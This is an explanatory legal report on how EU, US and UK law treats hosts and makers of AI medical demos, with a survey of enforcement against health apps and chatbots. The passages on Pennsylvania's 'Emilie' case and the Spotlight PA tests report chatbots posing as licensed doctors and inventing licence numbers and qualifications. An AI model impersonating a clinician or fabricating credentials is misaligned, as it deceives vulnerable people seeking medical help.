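Promoting a demo is riskier than running it. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the Court of Justice held that a marketplace loses the protection if it plays an active role that gives it knowledge of or control over the listings, for example by promoting particular offers. In a 2021 case about YouTube, the Court accepted that automatic recommendations and a search function do not by themselves amount to such a role. Hugging Face promotes demos under the heading "Space of the Week". If an employee tried version C (the chest X-ray reader) and featured it there, the company would find it hard to deny knowing about the page.

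Even then, the company would lose only its protection from liability, and someone would still have to show that it had broken a rule or caused harm. Under the DSA, a host does not lose this protection solely because it looks for illegal content in good faith, so the company has no legal reason to avoid checking its medical demos.

### Complaints, orders and monitoring in the EU

Article 16 of the DSA requires hosts to give people an easy way to report illegal content electronically. The Medical Device Coordination Group says that such notices give the host actual knowledge, after which it must make a timely and diligent decision. Under the Act, however, a notice has that effect only if a diligent host could see that the content is illegal without a detailed legal examination.

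That condition matters for medical demos because deciding whether one breaks device law usually requires working out its intended purpose and whether its maker acts commercially. A complaint that "this Space is an unapproved medical device" probably doesn't give the host enough information, but a complaint about a page that sells melanoma checks for €5, names a company and shows no CE marking probably does.

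The DSA defines illegal content as information that, in itself or in relation to an activity, does not comply with EU or national law. If the student's free demo falls outside the MDR because it is not commercial, it does not break the MDR, so the host has no device-law reason to remove it. Other laws may still apply, such as data protection law if the demo stores visitors' symptoms.

National authorities can also order a host to act against illegal content. The order must identify its legal basis, explain why the content is illegal, give its exact location and cover no more territory than necessary. The host must then tell the authority without undue delay what it has done. The power to order removal comes from other EU or national law, including the MDR's provision on online services, not from the DSA itself.

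An authority can also order a host to identify a user, but the host has to provide only information it already collects for its service. Hugging Face's terms mention an email address, username and full name, plus payment details for people who buy something. For a free account, a regulator might get little more than an email address and whatever name the student typed.

Article 8 forbids general monitoring obligations, so no authority can require Hugging Face to scan all its demos for unapproved devices, for example by searching for words such as "diagnosis" or "triage". Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess each year how their services might spread illegal content, and reduce the risks they find. The Commission has put Apple's App Store and Google Play in this category, but Hugging Face does not appear to be in it.

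### Trader checks

The DSA has stricter rules for online marketplaces, meaning platforms where consumers can conclude contracts with traders at a distance. The European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026) counts app stores as marketplaces. A marketplace must collect a trader's name and contact details, make best efforts to check them, and design its pages so that traders can display the product information that EU law requires.

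For medical software, the Medical Device Coordination Group lists that information. The mandatory items include:

- the manufacturer's name, address and EU registration number
- a symbol or statement showing that the product is a medical device
- a clear description of its intended purpose
- urgent warnings
- a link to the electronic instructions for use
- the unique device identification number.

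The group also recommends that platforms separate medical devices from health and lifestyle apps, and open the medical device category only to makers who provide this information. That would help patients on a site where most makers provide it, but on a site full of hobbyists, nearly every medical demo would end up among the health and lifestyle apps, and some visitors could conclude that a triage chatbot is harmless.

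The DSA defines a trader as someone acting for purposes relating to their trade, business, craft or profession. A student who posts a free demo for fun is not a trader, so the platform has no duty under these rules to verify the student's identity. A start-up offering a free trial is a trader. But Hugging Face's demo pages have no checkout, and it is unclear whether a visitor who tries a free demo enters into a contract with its maker. EU consumer law sometimes treats the supply of a free digital service as a contract when the user provides personal data in exchange. If that applied to a start-up's demo, the platform could be a marketplace for that page, even if it did not intend to be one.

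A marketplace must also make reasonable efforts to check at random whether official databases list products on its site as illegal. A hobby demo that nobody has reported will not be in such a database, and checking for missing registrations would be a separate task. Platforms with fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million are generally exempt from the marketplace rules, which excludes many of the smaller sites where people share AI programs.

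### FDA's policy on app stores and hosts

Under FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022), the owners of app stores are not manufacturers if they only provide access to other people's medical apps. The same goes for cloud hosts, data centres, application hosting services and companies that supply software development kits. None of them has to register with FDA, list products or apply for premarket review. FDA's summary page, *Device Software Functions Including Mobile Medical Applications*, repeats the point about app stores.

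The policy's definition of a manufacturer includes a person who creates medical software and gives users access to it through a website subscription, software as a service or "other similar means". This describes the student fairly well, so on a typical hosted demo the student is the manufacturer under FDA's policy and Hugging Face is not, even though the company owns the computers.

A host can cross that line by doing a manufacturer's work, which FDA says includes labelling, relabelling or modifying a medical app, or assembling one from existing components. If a platform wrote its own description of version C as a tool that "finds pneumonia", or sorted uploads into a category called "diagnosis", its claim to be only a distributor would be weaker. The button that turns a model into a demo is less of a concern because it works the same way for every model and adds no medical purpose.

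FDA's policy isn't binding, and it exempts hosts only from duties that fall on manufacturers. The law also prohibits anyone from introducing an adulterated or misbranded device into interstate commerce, or causing its introduction. In 2022, FDA applied the equivalent rule for drugs in a warning letter to Amazon about mole-removal products that Amazon had stored and shipped for other sellers. A company that runs a demo on its own servers is arguably closer to Amazon's role in that case than to a site that only lists products, but FDA's explicit reassurance to hosting services makes a similar letter to Hugging Face unlikely.

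### Section 230

American hosts have a second and much broader protection. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, nobody may treat the provider of an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provides. Courts have applied this to many kinds of civil claim, including negligence. Since *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), they have mostly held that hosts keep this protection even after receiving a complaint. If a visitor tells Hugging Face that version A told someone having a heart attack to go back to bed, the company does not lose its immunity by leaving the page online.

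Section 230 can also block civil claims by the government. In *United States v. eBay* (2024), a federal district court relied partly on Section 230 to dismiss claims that eBay had broken environmental laws by letting sellers list banned pesticides and devices that defeat emissions controls. If other courts followed that decision, a host could raise the same defence against a civil case under the device statute. Section 230 does not affect federal criminal law, and distributing a misbranded device can be a crime, but a prosecution of a host over a student's demo seems very unlikely.

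The main dispute concerns text that the platform's computers generate. Section 230 covers information from "another" provider, and it defines a provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. Several parties have a part in version A's reply to a visitor. The student wrote the instructions, a company trained the model, the visitor typed the question, and Hugging Face supplied the chip.

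Many courts ask whether the defendant materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. This test comes from a 2008 case in which the housing site Roommates.com lost protection because it required users to answer questions about their sex, sexual orientation and children. Hugging Face looks safe under this test because its chips run a triage agent in the same way as a hot dog recogniser, so they contribute nothing to the medical error. A platform that supplied its own model or wrote the medical instructions would have a much weaker case.

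People who doubt that Section 230 covers generative AI mostly have those stronger cases in mind. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI goes beyond picking or sorting other people's content when it writes something itself, and that Section 230 would not protect what it writes. The Court then decided the case without ruling on Section 230. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the provision, have also said that it does not cover generative AI. The lawsuits so far are against companies that built and run their own chatbots, so they may not settle the position of a company that hosts someone else's.

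Featuring a demo may weaken a host's position in the US as well. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not protect TikTok when its algorithm recommended a dangerous video challenge to a child, because the recommendation was TikTok's own expression. Other appeals courts have held that Section 230 does protect recommendations. In a court that followed *Anderson*, a "Space of the Week" chosen by staff would be easier to challenge than an algorithm's recommendation.

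### The Online Safety Act and MHRA's powers

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 applies to services on which users can encounter content that other users have posted. Ofcom, the regulator, confirmed in an open letter in November 2024 that this includes sites where people create and share chatbots, and that the chatbots' output counts as user-generated content. Hosting platforms for AI demos therefore seem to be covered if they have a sufficient link to the UK. Covered services must assess the risk of illegal content, have systems to remove it quickly once they know about it, and offer ways to complain. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

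The Act does little about unapproved medical devices, however. Its definition of illegal content excludes offences concerning the safety or quality of goods, or the performance of a service by someone not qualified to perform it, unless they are on a list of priority offences. That list does not include breaches of device law. One of these exclusions would probably apply whether a court saw a triage chatbot as a product or as a service.

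The Act matters more for what a medical demo tells people. Encouraging suicide is a priority offence, and so is fraud, which would cover a fake AI cancer test that takes people's money. Platforms that children are likely to use must also protect them from content that encourages taking harmful substances or harmful quantities of a substance. Hugging Face accepts users from the age of 13, so a demo that recommends a dangerous dose to a teenager could be a problem for the platform under these rules, whether or not the demo is a medical device.

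MHRA's powers come from the Medicines and Medical Devices Act 2021. The agency can serve a compliance notice, which requires someone to correct a suspected breach of device law, or a suspension notice, which restricts the supply of a device for up to six months to protect health or safety. Ignoring either notice is an offence. These powers look broad enough to cover a host that supplies a device, but it is unclear whether a host that runs a student's program is supplying it. An ordinary email from MHRA linking to the page would probably work faster than a notice.

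British and foreign hosts also have an older defence under the Electronic Commerce Regulations 2002. A host is not liable for stored information if it does not know about the unlawful activity and acts quickly once it does. The EU rule is similar, but the British one can have more practical effect on hobby demos. A student's free demo that is a device is likely to be unlawful in Great Britain, so a complaint about it can give the host knowledge of a breach. In the EU, the same complaint may be about a page that breaks no device rule.

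The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 allows ministers to impose new duties on online marketplaces, but it excludes medical devices.

### Compensation for injured visitors

Device law is mostly enforced by regulators, so a person harmed by a demo needs a separate claim for compensation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without the injured person having to prove fault. It explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and it covers medically recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury. It is due to apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

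Breaking device law can make such a claim easier to win. Courts must presume that a product is defective if the claimant shows that it does not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. A start-up that puts version A online without a CE marking runs a high risk of facing this presumption.

The directive's exclusion for non-commercial open-source software does not strictly cover many hosted demos, because the maker has hidden the code or has not chosen a licence that lets others reuse it. A hobbyist in that position still has a defence, because a manufacturer is not liable under the directive if it has neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service, and the directive defines both as requiring a commercial activity. National negligence law still applies, so a student who knew that the agent was giving dangerous advice and left it online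 could face a claim.

Another question is whether advice can be a defective product. In a 2021 case about the Austrian newspaper *Krone*, a reader followed a health tip to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the author had meant minutes. The Court of Justice held that the inaccurate tip did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive, however, covers software itself, and a program that gives a particular patient wrong advice malfunctions in a way that a printed page does not, which weakens any comparison a maker might draw between a chatbot's reply and the newspaper's tip.

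A platform is liable in place of a manufacturer only if it lets consumers conclude contracts with traders and presents the product so that an average consumer would think that the platform, or someone under its control, provides it. Even then, it can avoid liability by identifying a responsible business in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of the injured person's request. This gives marketplaces a reason to keep good records of traders. The rule is unlikely to help someone harmed by a student's free demo, because the student is not a trader.

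Each member state has to write the directive into its own law, and some will probably be late. Germany's justice ministry published its draft law in September 2025. If a state misses the deadline, an injured person cannot rely on the directive directly against a private company or a student. Courts there keep applying the old national law and interpret it in line with the directive as far as they can.

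The UK keeps its Consumer Protection Act 1987, which defines products as goods or electricity and does not clearly cover software that people use online. It also gives a defence to someone who supplied a product outside any business and without a view to profit. In Great Britain, the student with a free triage agent may therefore owe a manufacturer's full regulatory duties but have a complete defence to a product liability claim.

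### What the hosts' own terms require

In practice, a host's terms may matter more than any of these statutes, because the host can remove a demo without proving anything. Hugging Face's terms make users solely responsible for what they post, ban unlawful or misleading content, and allow the company to remove anything at its discretion "if we have a concern". They do not mention medical use, so a student who reads them would learn that the demo must comply with the law, but not that device law might apply.

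Most hobbyists probably don't realise that Hugging Face's terms require them to cover the company's legal costs and other liabilities arising from their content. If an injured visitor sued Hugging Face over version A, the company could ask the student to pay for its defence. The terms also limit the company's liability to $50 for free services, although courts in Europe and the UK are unlikely to apply that limit to a consumer's injury claim.

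Hugging Face also has a separate content policy. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, from a service that archives companies' terms, dates the policy to April 2025 and lists the penalties as removing or disabling content and suspending or closing accounts. Rules quoted in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* ban cryptomining and offering rewards for likes, and another ConductAtlas page quotes rules on harassment, sexual content, terrorism, privacy and intellectual property. None of the quoted rules concerns medical advice or diagnosis, so a complaint about a triage demo would have to rely on the general ban on unlawful content.

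Anyone can report a Hugging Face demo through a menu on its page. Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that the reporter chooses a reason, such as a legal or ethical issue, and that the report opens a public discussion. This suits complaints about broken code better than medical complaints, because a patient would have to describe the harm in front of strangers, including the maker. When the company introduced its current approach in *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), it said that it preferred users and makers to resolve conflicts together, with staff "intervening only when necessary". Automattic, which runs the blog host WordPress.com, describes a more conventional process in its *EU Notices of Illegal Content*, where staff review every notice before deciding.

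Copies of a demo may stay online after the original is removed. Hugging Face says it will try to delete a user's repositories within 90 days after the account closes, but not copies that other users have made.

Other companies that distribute people's AI programs have rules about medicine. Apple warns in its App Store review guidelines that medical apps may face greater scrutiny, and it requires developers to disclose the data and methods behind accuracy claims. It also says that apps providing services in highly regulated fields, including health care, should come from a legal entity and not an individual developer. OpenAI, whose users can build and share custom versions of ChatGPT, updated its usage policies in October 2025 to bar tailored medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Under Apple's rule, a student with no company could have trouble publishing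 version A as an iPhone app, while on Hugging Face the student needs only an account and one of the available slots.

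## Enforcement against health apps and medical chatbots

A hobbyist whose medical demo breaks the rules will probably never hear from a regulator. Most public enforcement against health apps has targeted companies, and the few individuals involved were usually selling something. The case closest to a hosted demo is Pennsylvania's 2026 lawsuit over a chatbot character that posed as a psychiatrist on a free website. The state sued the company that ran the site, not the person who wrote the character.

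### FDA's letters to software makers

In April 2013 Biosense Technologies, an Indian start-up, released uChek, a 99-cent iPhone app for reading urine test strips. The user dipped a strip made by Siemens or Bayer, and the app read its colours with the phone's camera and reported glucose, protein and other substances. FDA had already cleared the strips. On 21 May, less than four weeks after the release, FDA wrote to Biosense. According to *FDA Sends Letter to Mobile App Developer* (Allis, 2013), FDA objected because the phone was analysing the strips. In FDA's view the phone and app together worked as an automated strip reader, which needed its own 510(k) clearance.

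Press coverage prompted the letter. According to Medtech Insight's *Biosense Modifies Urinalysis App To Comply With FDA* (2013), FDA wrote after the trade newsletter The Gray Sheet ran an article assessing the app's regulatory status. In *uChek app is currently FDA registered as Class I device*, Dolan confirmed on FDA's website that Biosense had registered the app in the lowest risk class, so the dispute was about whether it also needed clearance. Biosense submitted a 510(k) for the full version and released a "Lite" version.

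FDA had used a mild letter known by its opening words, "It has come to our attention". Ropes & Gray's *FDA Scrutinizes Mobile Medical App* (2013) explains that FDA's office for diagnostic tests appeared to use them where the rules were uncertain, and that it had disclosed only a limited number of them. FDA may therefore have contacted other small developers without the public knowing.

A warning letter is more formal. It lists violations and asks for a plan to correct them, and FDA normally publishes it. In 2021 the agency sent one to Owlet, whose "smart sock" measured babies' heart rate and oxygen levels. Owlet stopped selling the sock in the US and received authorisation for a new version two years later. In 2023 FDA told Abiomed, which makes heart pumps for hospitals, that it needed authorisation for software that let clinicians monitor the pumps remotely. Unlike hobbyists, both companies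 were selling commercial products.

Some of the 2025 letters involved software closer to the demos people post online. Exer Labs made an app called Exer Scan that analysed how a person moved. The company said on its website that the app could "screen and treat Parkinson's, TB, Cerebral Palsy and more", according to Medtech Insight's *AI-Based Screening Tool For Musculoskeletal Issues Gets US FDA Warning Letter*. In February, FDA told the company to change its marketing or stop distributing the app until it had full premarket approval.

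FDA wrote to SeniorLife Technologies in August after an inspection. Hogan Lovells' *FDA enforcement against SeniorLife, Whoop signal new line in the sand* describes the company's product as diagnostic AI marketed without clearance. Arnall Golden Gregory's *AI Claims — Yay or Oy?*, apparently about the same letter, adds that the company never explicitly mentioned diagnosis. It had promoted its exercise and rehabilitation software as able to assess or predict risks such as falls and cognitive decline, and FDA treated those claims as evidence of a medical use. The law firm warns that "detect", "predict" and "screen" can have this effect whether or not the company intends it. Hobbyists often use the same words because they are ordinary machine learning terms.

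The letters also show what FDA expects of a maker whose program it treats as a device. Hogan Lovells discusses a letter to a company that had relied on an exemption from the 510(k) requirement for its AI diagnostic product. FDA explained the limits of that exemption and found that the company had not developed large parts of the quality system that most device makers need. Most students would have no quality system.

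In July 2025, FDA sent WHOOP a warning letter over a wristband feature that estimates blood pressure, which the company presented as a wellness tool. FDA said a blood pressure estimate is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, so a wellness label did not exempt the feature from device law. WHOOP publicly disputed this, and FDA Law Blog wrote that the agency was "on thin ice" and had invented the concept. Six months after the letter, FDA issued the wellness guidance that allows such estimates under certain conditions, which largely invalidated the letter's reasoning.

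FDA changed its position without a new statute, court ruling or public consultation, and it could change it back, which is a reason not to read too much into any single letter.

FDA's 2026 letters offer little evidence about medical AI. Covington's *FDA Advertising and Promotion Enforcement Activities Update* (2026) reports that two of the FDA offices that police device marketing posted no warning letters on the subject in the period it covers. It does list a June letter to Happiest Baby, the maker of a motorised cot. Two other letters from the year involved software or AI, but neither was about a program that gives medical advice:

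- **Beta Bionics** makes insulin pumps and dosing software. FDA cited failures in manufacturing and in reporting problems, according to Al-Faruque (2026), in *FDA cites companies for CGMP, marketing authorization, and clinical trial violations*.
- **Purolea Cosmetics Lab** had relied too heavily on AI to write drug specifications and production records, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing*.

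FDA's usual ways of finding violations lead it to businesses. For example, Covington's *FDA Advertising and Promotion Enforcement Activities* (2026), which covers the previous year, describes a letter to the wound-care company Next Science that followed an inspection and a review of its website. King & Spalding's *2025 Device Marketing Enforcement Letters* records where FDA found each claim it objected to, and its first entry concerns a brochure for a needleless injector. A student who posts a demo has no brochure for FDA to review, and FDA doesn't routinely inspect people who have never registered.

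### The Federal Trade Commission's app cases

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices, so it can act against a seller for making false or unsupported claims about an app without showing that the app is a medical device.

The FTC's first cases on health claims for mobile apps, in 2011, were against people running very small businesses. AcneApp and Acne Pwner displayed coloured light on the phone's screen, which users held against their skin to treat acne. The FTC alleged that the makers had no good evidence that this worked. One of the two men behind AcneApp, which cost $1.99, was a dermatologist. Andrew Finkle, who traded as Acne Pwner, charged 99 cents, had about 3,300 downloads, and paid $1,700 to settle. His case is probably the closest the FTC has come to pursuing a hobbyist over a health app, though he had customers and made advertising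 claims.

In 2015 the FTC acted against the sellers of MelApp and Mole Detective, two apps that cost less than $5. The user photographed a mole and entered details about it, and the app calculated a risk of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The FTC alleged that the sellers could not support their claims of accuracy. MelApp's company agreed to pay $17,963. The original developer of Mole Detective and its owner agreed to pay $3,930, and a court later ordered its second marketer and his company to pay about $58,600. The two settlements also barred claims about detecting melanoma unless human clinical tests supported them.

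Maureen Ohlhausen, one of the five commissioners, dissented. She thought the majority had read too much into the advertisements and demanded too much evidence, which could discourage useful health apps. Her objection would be stronger for a free demo that openly reports its error rates. The FTC's case was about advertising, so the agency would have little to challenge if a maker made few claims.

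The case over the Instant Blood Pressure app involved far more money. Users placed a finger over the phone's camera and held the phone to their chest, and the app displayed a blood pressure reading. Aura Labs sold it for $3.99 or $4.99 between June 2014 and July 2015 and took in about $600,000. Researchers later compared the app with proper monitors and found that it gave reassuring readings to nearly four in five people with high blood pressure. In December 2016 Aura Labs and its co-founder settled with the FTC, which suspended the $595,945 judgment because they could not pay. The FTC had alleged that the co-founder posted a five-star review of the app without disclosing the connection.

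The FTC's newer AI cases follow the same approach. In 2024 it acted against DoNotPay for advertising a "robot lawyer" without testing whether the chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay paid $193,000. The same theory would fit an untested chatbot advertised as an "AI doctor". In September 2025 the FTC also ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI, to provide information for a study of companion chatbots, without accusing them of wrongdoing.

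The student with a free triage agent faces less risk from the FTC than from FDA. The FTC's power over deception covers conduct in or affecting commerce, so a free demo with no advertising, subscription or company behind it is a weak target for enforcement. The demo would also have no customers for the FTC to refund.

### State laws on AI that poses as a clinician

American states license doctors and other health professionals, and practising without a licence is illegal even if the practitioner doesn't charge. States can therefore use licensing laws against medical chatbots and avoid most of the arguments about whether a chatbot is a medical device or is commercially distributed.

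Several states have added laws specifically about AI. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada. The Illinois law of August 2025 forbids any individual, corporation or entity from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000. Nevada's law, from the same summer, forbids AI providers from offering systems programmed to do the work of a mental health professional, with penalties of up to $15,000.

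A hobbyist who posts a demo called "AI Therapist" could clearly be an "individual" under the Illinois law, which does not require a sale. The law exempts self-help materials that are open to the public and do not claim to offer therapy. A page of breathing exercises would be exempt, but a chatbot that asks about a visitor's childhood and proposes a treatment plan probably would not. These laws cover mental health, so they don't apply to version C (the chest X-ray reader), and they apply to version A (the triage chatbot) only if it starts treating psychological problems.

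California's law covers a broader subject but forbids less. Since January 2026, people who develop or deploy an AI system may not use words or design features that imply a licensed human is giving the advice. The state's licensing boards enforce the law. Version A could comply by identifying itself as a program and never claiming to be a nurse. However, makers often begin their instructions to a model with something like "You are an experienced emergency physician", and a demo with such instructions may well answer yes if a visitor asks whether it is a doctor.

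State attorneys general can also use consumer protection law. In 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, whose generative AI summarises patients' records for hospitals, over allegedly misleading statements about how rarely the AI made things up. Pieces paid no penalty but agreed to be more open about the product's limits. A case closer to the hobbyist one began in August 2025, when Attorney General Ken Paxton opened an investigation of Character.AI and Meta AI Studio, two services on which users can create chatbots. His office alleged in *Attorney General Ken Paxton Investigates Meta and Character.AI for Misleading Children* (2025) that chatbots on such platforms had impersonated licensed mental health professionals and fabricated qualifications.

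Texas sent Meta and Character.AI civil investigative demands, which are compulsory requests for information, according to Ticong (2025) in *Meta, Character.AI Accused of Misleading Kids With AI Tools 'Disguised as Therapy'*. JURIST's *Texas launches inquiry into deceptive advertising and privacy risks* (2025) notes that the companies' bots often appeared as a "psychologist" or "therapist". In 2025, Character.AI said that its characters are fictional and that it adds a warning to those with names like "doctor". Texas had not sued Character.AI by mid-October 2026.

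### Pennsylvania and the "Emilie" psychiatrist

On 1 May 2026, Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine asked a state court to stop Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, from practising medicine without a licence. Fortune (2026) quotes the governor's office calling the suit a "first of its kind enforcement action" by a governor. According to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* (2026), the state had never before sued a bot's owner over the bot's medical content.

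Character.AI resembles a hosting platform in some ways. Users describe a character, and the company's language model plays it for anyone who starts a chat. Users have created more than 18 million characters, according to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026). The basic service is free, and a premium plan costs $9.99 a month.

To build the state's case, an investigator in Harrisburg used a free account to search the site for "psychiatry" and chose "Emilie", a character described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." The investigator told the character they felt sad, empty and tired. The character mentioned depression, offered an assessment, and replied that deciding whether medication could help was within what it could do as a doctor. It claimed to have trained at Imperial College London and to be licensed in Britain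 and Pennsylvania, and gave an invalid Pennsylvania licence number. By mid-April, users had interacted with the character about 45,500 times.

This account includes no injured patient, but Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act lets the board seek an injunction without showing that the conduct harmed anyone. The investigation came from a state task force that had been looking for chatbots posing as licensed professionals since February, according to White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors*.

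The legal theory is untested. The petition accuses the company of practising medicine by "allowing" a character that claims to be a licensed doctor to talk to the public. The Act regulates what a "person" does, and the company can argue that it supplied a tool for fiction, not medical care. Section 230 could be another defence, though Character.AI runs its own model, which weakens the claim that the words came from someone else. The state can answer the fiction argument by pointing out that a visitor who describes real symptoms and gets a licence number may reasonably take the conversation seriously.

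Pennsylvania had practical reasons to sue Character Technologies, since the company could stop every such character at once, while an order against whoever wrote "Emilie" would have removed only one. But the state's theory could also extend to individuals, because the Act makes it unlawful for "any person" to practise or offer to practise without a licence. A student whose demo claims to be a doctor would be easier to connect to that claim than a company with 18 million characters. Version A is in a better position if it never claims a licence, because the false licence is central to the state's case.

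Other sites had the same problem. After the lawsuit, a reporter for Spotlight PA tested 10 popular companion and role-playing services by describing symptoms to doctor characters and asking for a diagnosis. White reports that bots on five of them, Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI, gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers. On some services the reporter had to create the doctor character first. A model that stays in character can do this even if the company never intended it for medical use.

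### Character.AI's bankruptcy and the other chatbot lawsuits

The Pennsylvania court does not appear to have ruled on the petition by early December 2026. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October with more than $50 million of debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The company blamed high development costs and potential liabilities from litigation. Bankruptcy pauses most lawsuits against a company, but it generally does not stop a government from enforcing laws that protect public health and safety.

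Two days later, 40 attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that any sale of the business must address their concerns. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes characters that presented themselves as psychologists, therapists and doctors, and the private conversations about mental health that the company had collected. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) lists the conditions the states want any buyer to accept, including removing characters that claim to be therapists, doctors or lawyers. The states had tried and failed to reach an agreement with the company before the bankruptcy.

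Their notice was not a lawsuit, and at that point Kentucky was the only state whose attorney general had sued the company, in January 2026, mainly over harm to children. In November, 41 states and the District of Columbia jointly opposed the sale of users' data (Giella, 2026, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). The court scheduled an auction for 1 December and a hearing on the sale for 3 and 4 December (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). Disney had made an opening bid of $20 million for some of the assets. If the characters move to a new owner, the states may have to start again with that owner.

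Families have also sued Character.AI. In the best-known case, Megan Garcia alleged that the app had caused the death of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the claims to proceed. The judge was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech, and treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in its design rather than the ideas in its output. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, follows the case through court records to October 2026, when the parties settled and permanently ended it. Three other family cases against the company ended the same way. No court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury.

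The ruling is the closest any court has come to the free speech question that medical demos raise, but it resolves little. It was an early decision by one trial judge about a commercial app, and the settlement means no appeal court will review it. Its distinction between design and ideas could still matter to a hobbyist, because a missing age check or emergency warning looks like a design defect, while a mistaken opinion about migraine looks more like speech.

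Newer suits target ChatGPT. Florida sued OpenAI under consumer protection law in June 2026, and at least six more states followed on 14 October. No court had ruled on those cases by late October, according to Moen. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a private, specifically medical claim by a pastor who alleges that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. All of these defendants have far more money than a student, which is one reason they are sued.

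### Competitors' lawsuits in Germany

In Germany, businesses enforce some medical device rules against each other. Breaking a rule meant to regulate market conduct may count as unfair competition, and a company's rivals can ask a civil court to stop it. The *Brain Products* case at the EU's Court of Justice began with such a complaint.

In 2024, the Higher Regional Court in Hamburg ruled that a dermatology app belonged in at least class IIa, rather than class I, where its maker had put it. Patients used the app to send photographs of skin problems and answer questions so that a dermatologist could assess them remotely. The court agreed with a competitor that Rule 11 of the MDR required a higher class because the app supplied information that doctors used for diagnosis, even if it did not make the diagnosis itself.

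The ruling worries small companies because a rival has the expertise to spot a wrong classification and a reason to complain. It poses little threat to hobbyists, because German unfair competition law applies to commercial conduct, and a student who gives away a triage agent is normally not competing with anyone in a legal sense. If the student starts charging, a competitor could act faster than any authority.

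### MHRA, symptom checkers and AI scribes

British enforcement has been quieter. The best-known dispute concerned Babylon Health, which offered a free symptom-checking chatbot to the public and had contracts with the NHS. From 2017 David Watkins, an NHS cancer doctor, posted examples online of chatbot advice that Watkins considered dangerous, including answers that missed possible heart attacks. Babylon had self-certified the chatbot as a class I device. In December 2020 the MHRA wrote to Watkins that the concerns were valid and that it shared them. The agency does not appear to have announced any penalty before Babylon collapsed in 2023.

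If several years of documented complaints about Babylon, a company with NHS contracts, produced no public sanction, a student's demo is unlikely to attract one. Babylon's case also suggests that the low British risk class makes it harder for MHRA to act, since it has to find problems with a self-certified device after release.

For AI scribes, which write up medical consultations, the authorities have relied on guidance and the NHS's power as a customer. In June 2025 NHS England warned hospitals and practices about scribes that did not meet its standards, and it now keeps a registry of suppliers. Mills & Reeve's *AVT* (2026) describes MHRA's July 2026 guidance as clarifying existing rules, not changing its approach. It reports that the Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which examines risks to NHS patients, began investigating scribes in hospitals in August 2026. The investigation's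 report is due in summer 2027 and will consider who is accountable for the tools' safety.

These methods work on companies that want NHS contracts. A hobbyist who never sells to the NHS has no contract to lose, but a clinician who uses the hobbyist's demo at work may have to explain that use to their employer.

### The cases by maker, price and channel

| Product | Who acted | Maker | Price to user | Channel |
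|---|---|---|---|---|
| AcneApp and Acne Pwner, 2011 | FTC | Individuals running small businesses | $1.99 and $0.99 | App stores |
| uChek, 2013 | FDA | Company | $0.99 | App store |
| MelApp and Mole Detective, 2015 | FTC | Companies and two individuals | Under $5 | App stores |
| Instant Blood Pressure, 2016 | FTC | Company and its co-founder | $3.99 or $4.99 | App stores |
| Babylon's chatbot, 2020 | MHRA, by letter to a critic | Company | Free | Company's app and website |
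| Dermatology app, 2024 | Competitor | Company | Commercial service | Company's app |
| Exer Scan, 2025 | FDA | Company | Commercial product | Mobile app |
| WHOOP, 2025 | FDA | Company | Subscription | Wristband and app |
| "Emilie", 2026 | Pennsylvania | Apparently a user, but the state sued the company | Free, with a paid plan | Website and app |

Neither a low price nor small size protected the makers in the table from enforcement, and the 99-cent apps drew action from two federal agencies. All the makers ran businesses, and most also advertised a medical benefit. The table includes no universities, although academic groups often publish diagnostic models, and no site whose main activity is hosting other people's models. Character.AI comes closest to such a site, but it supplied the model and kept the subscription money.

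### Why the record says little about jurisdiction

The public record also tends to miss small cases. Regulators usually publish formal letters and lawsuits, but a phone call, an email or a request to a host often leaves no public record. A student who got an email from FDA would probably delete the demo without any press coverage. Platforms' removals of pages after complaints would also go unreported.

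The cases that become public depend on someone noticing the product. A trade journalist brought uChek to FDA's attention, a rival went to court over the dermatology app, and Pennsylvania's task force searched for bots on a site with 20 million users. A demo with 50 visitors a week has no rivals or press coverage. Agencies also have limited staff, and a warning letter to a company has more effect than a warning letter to a student whose demo may be offline by summer.

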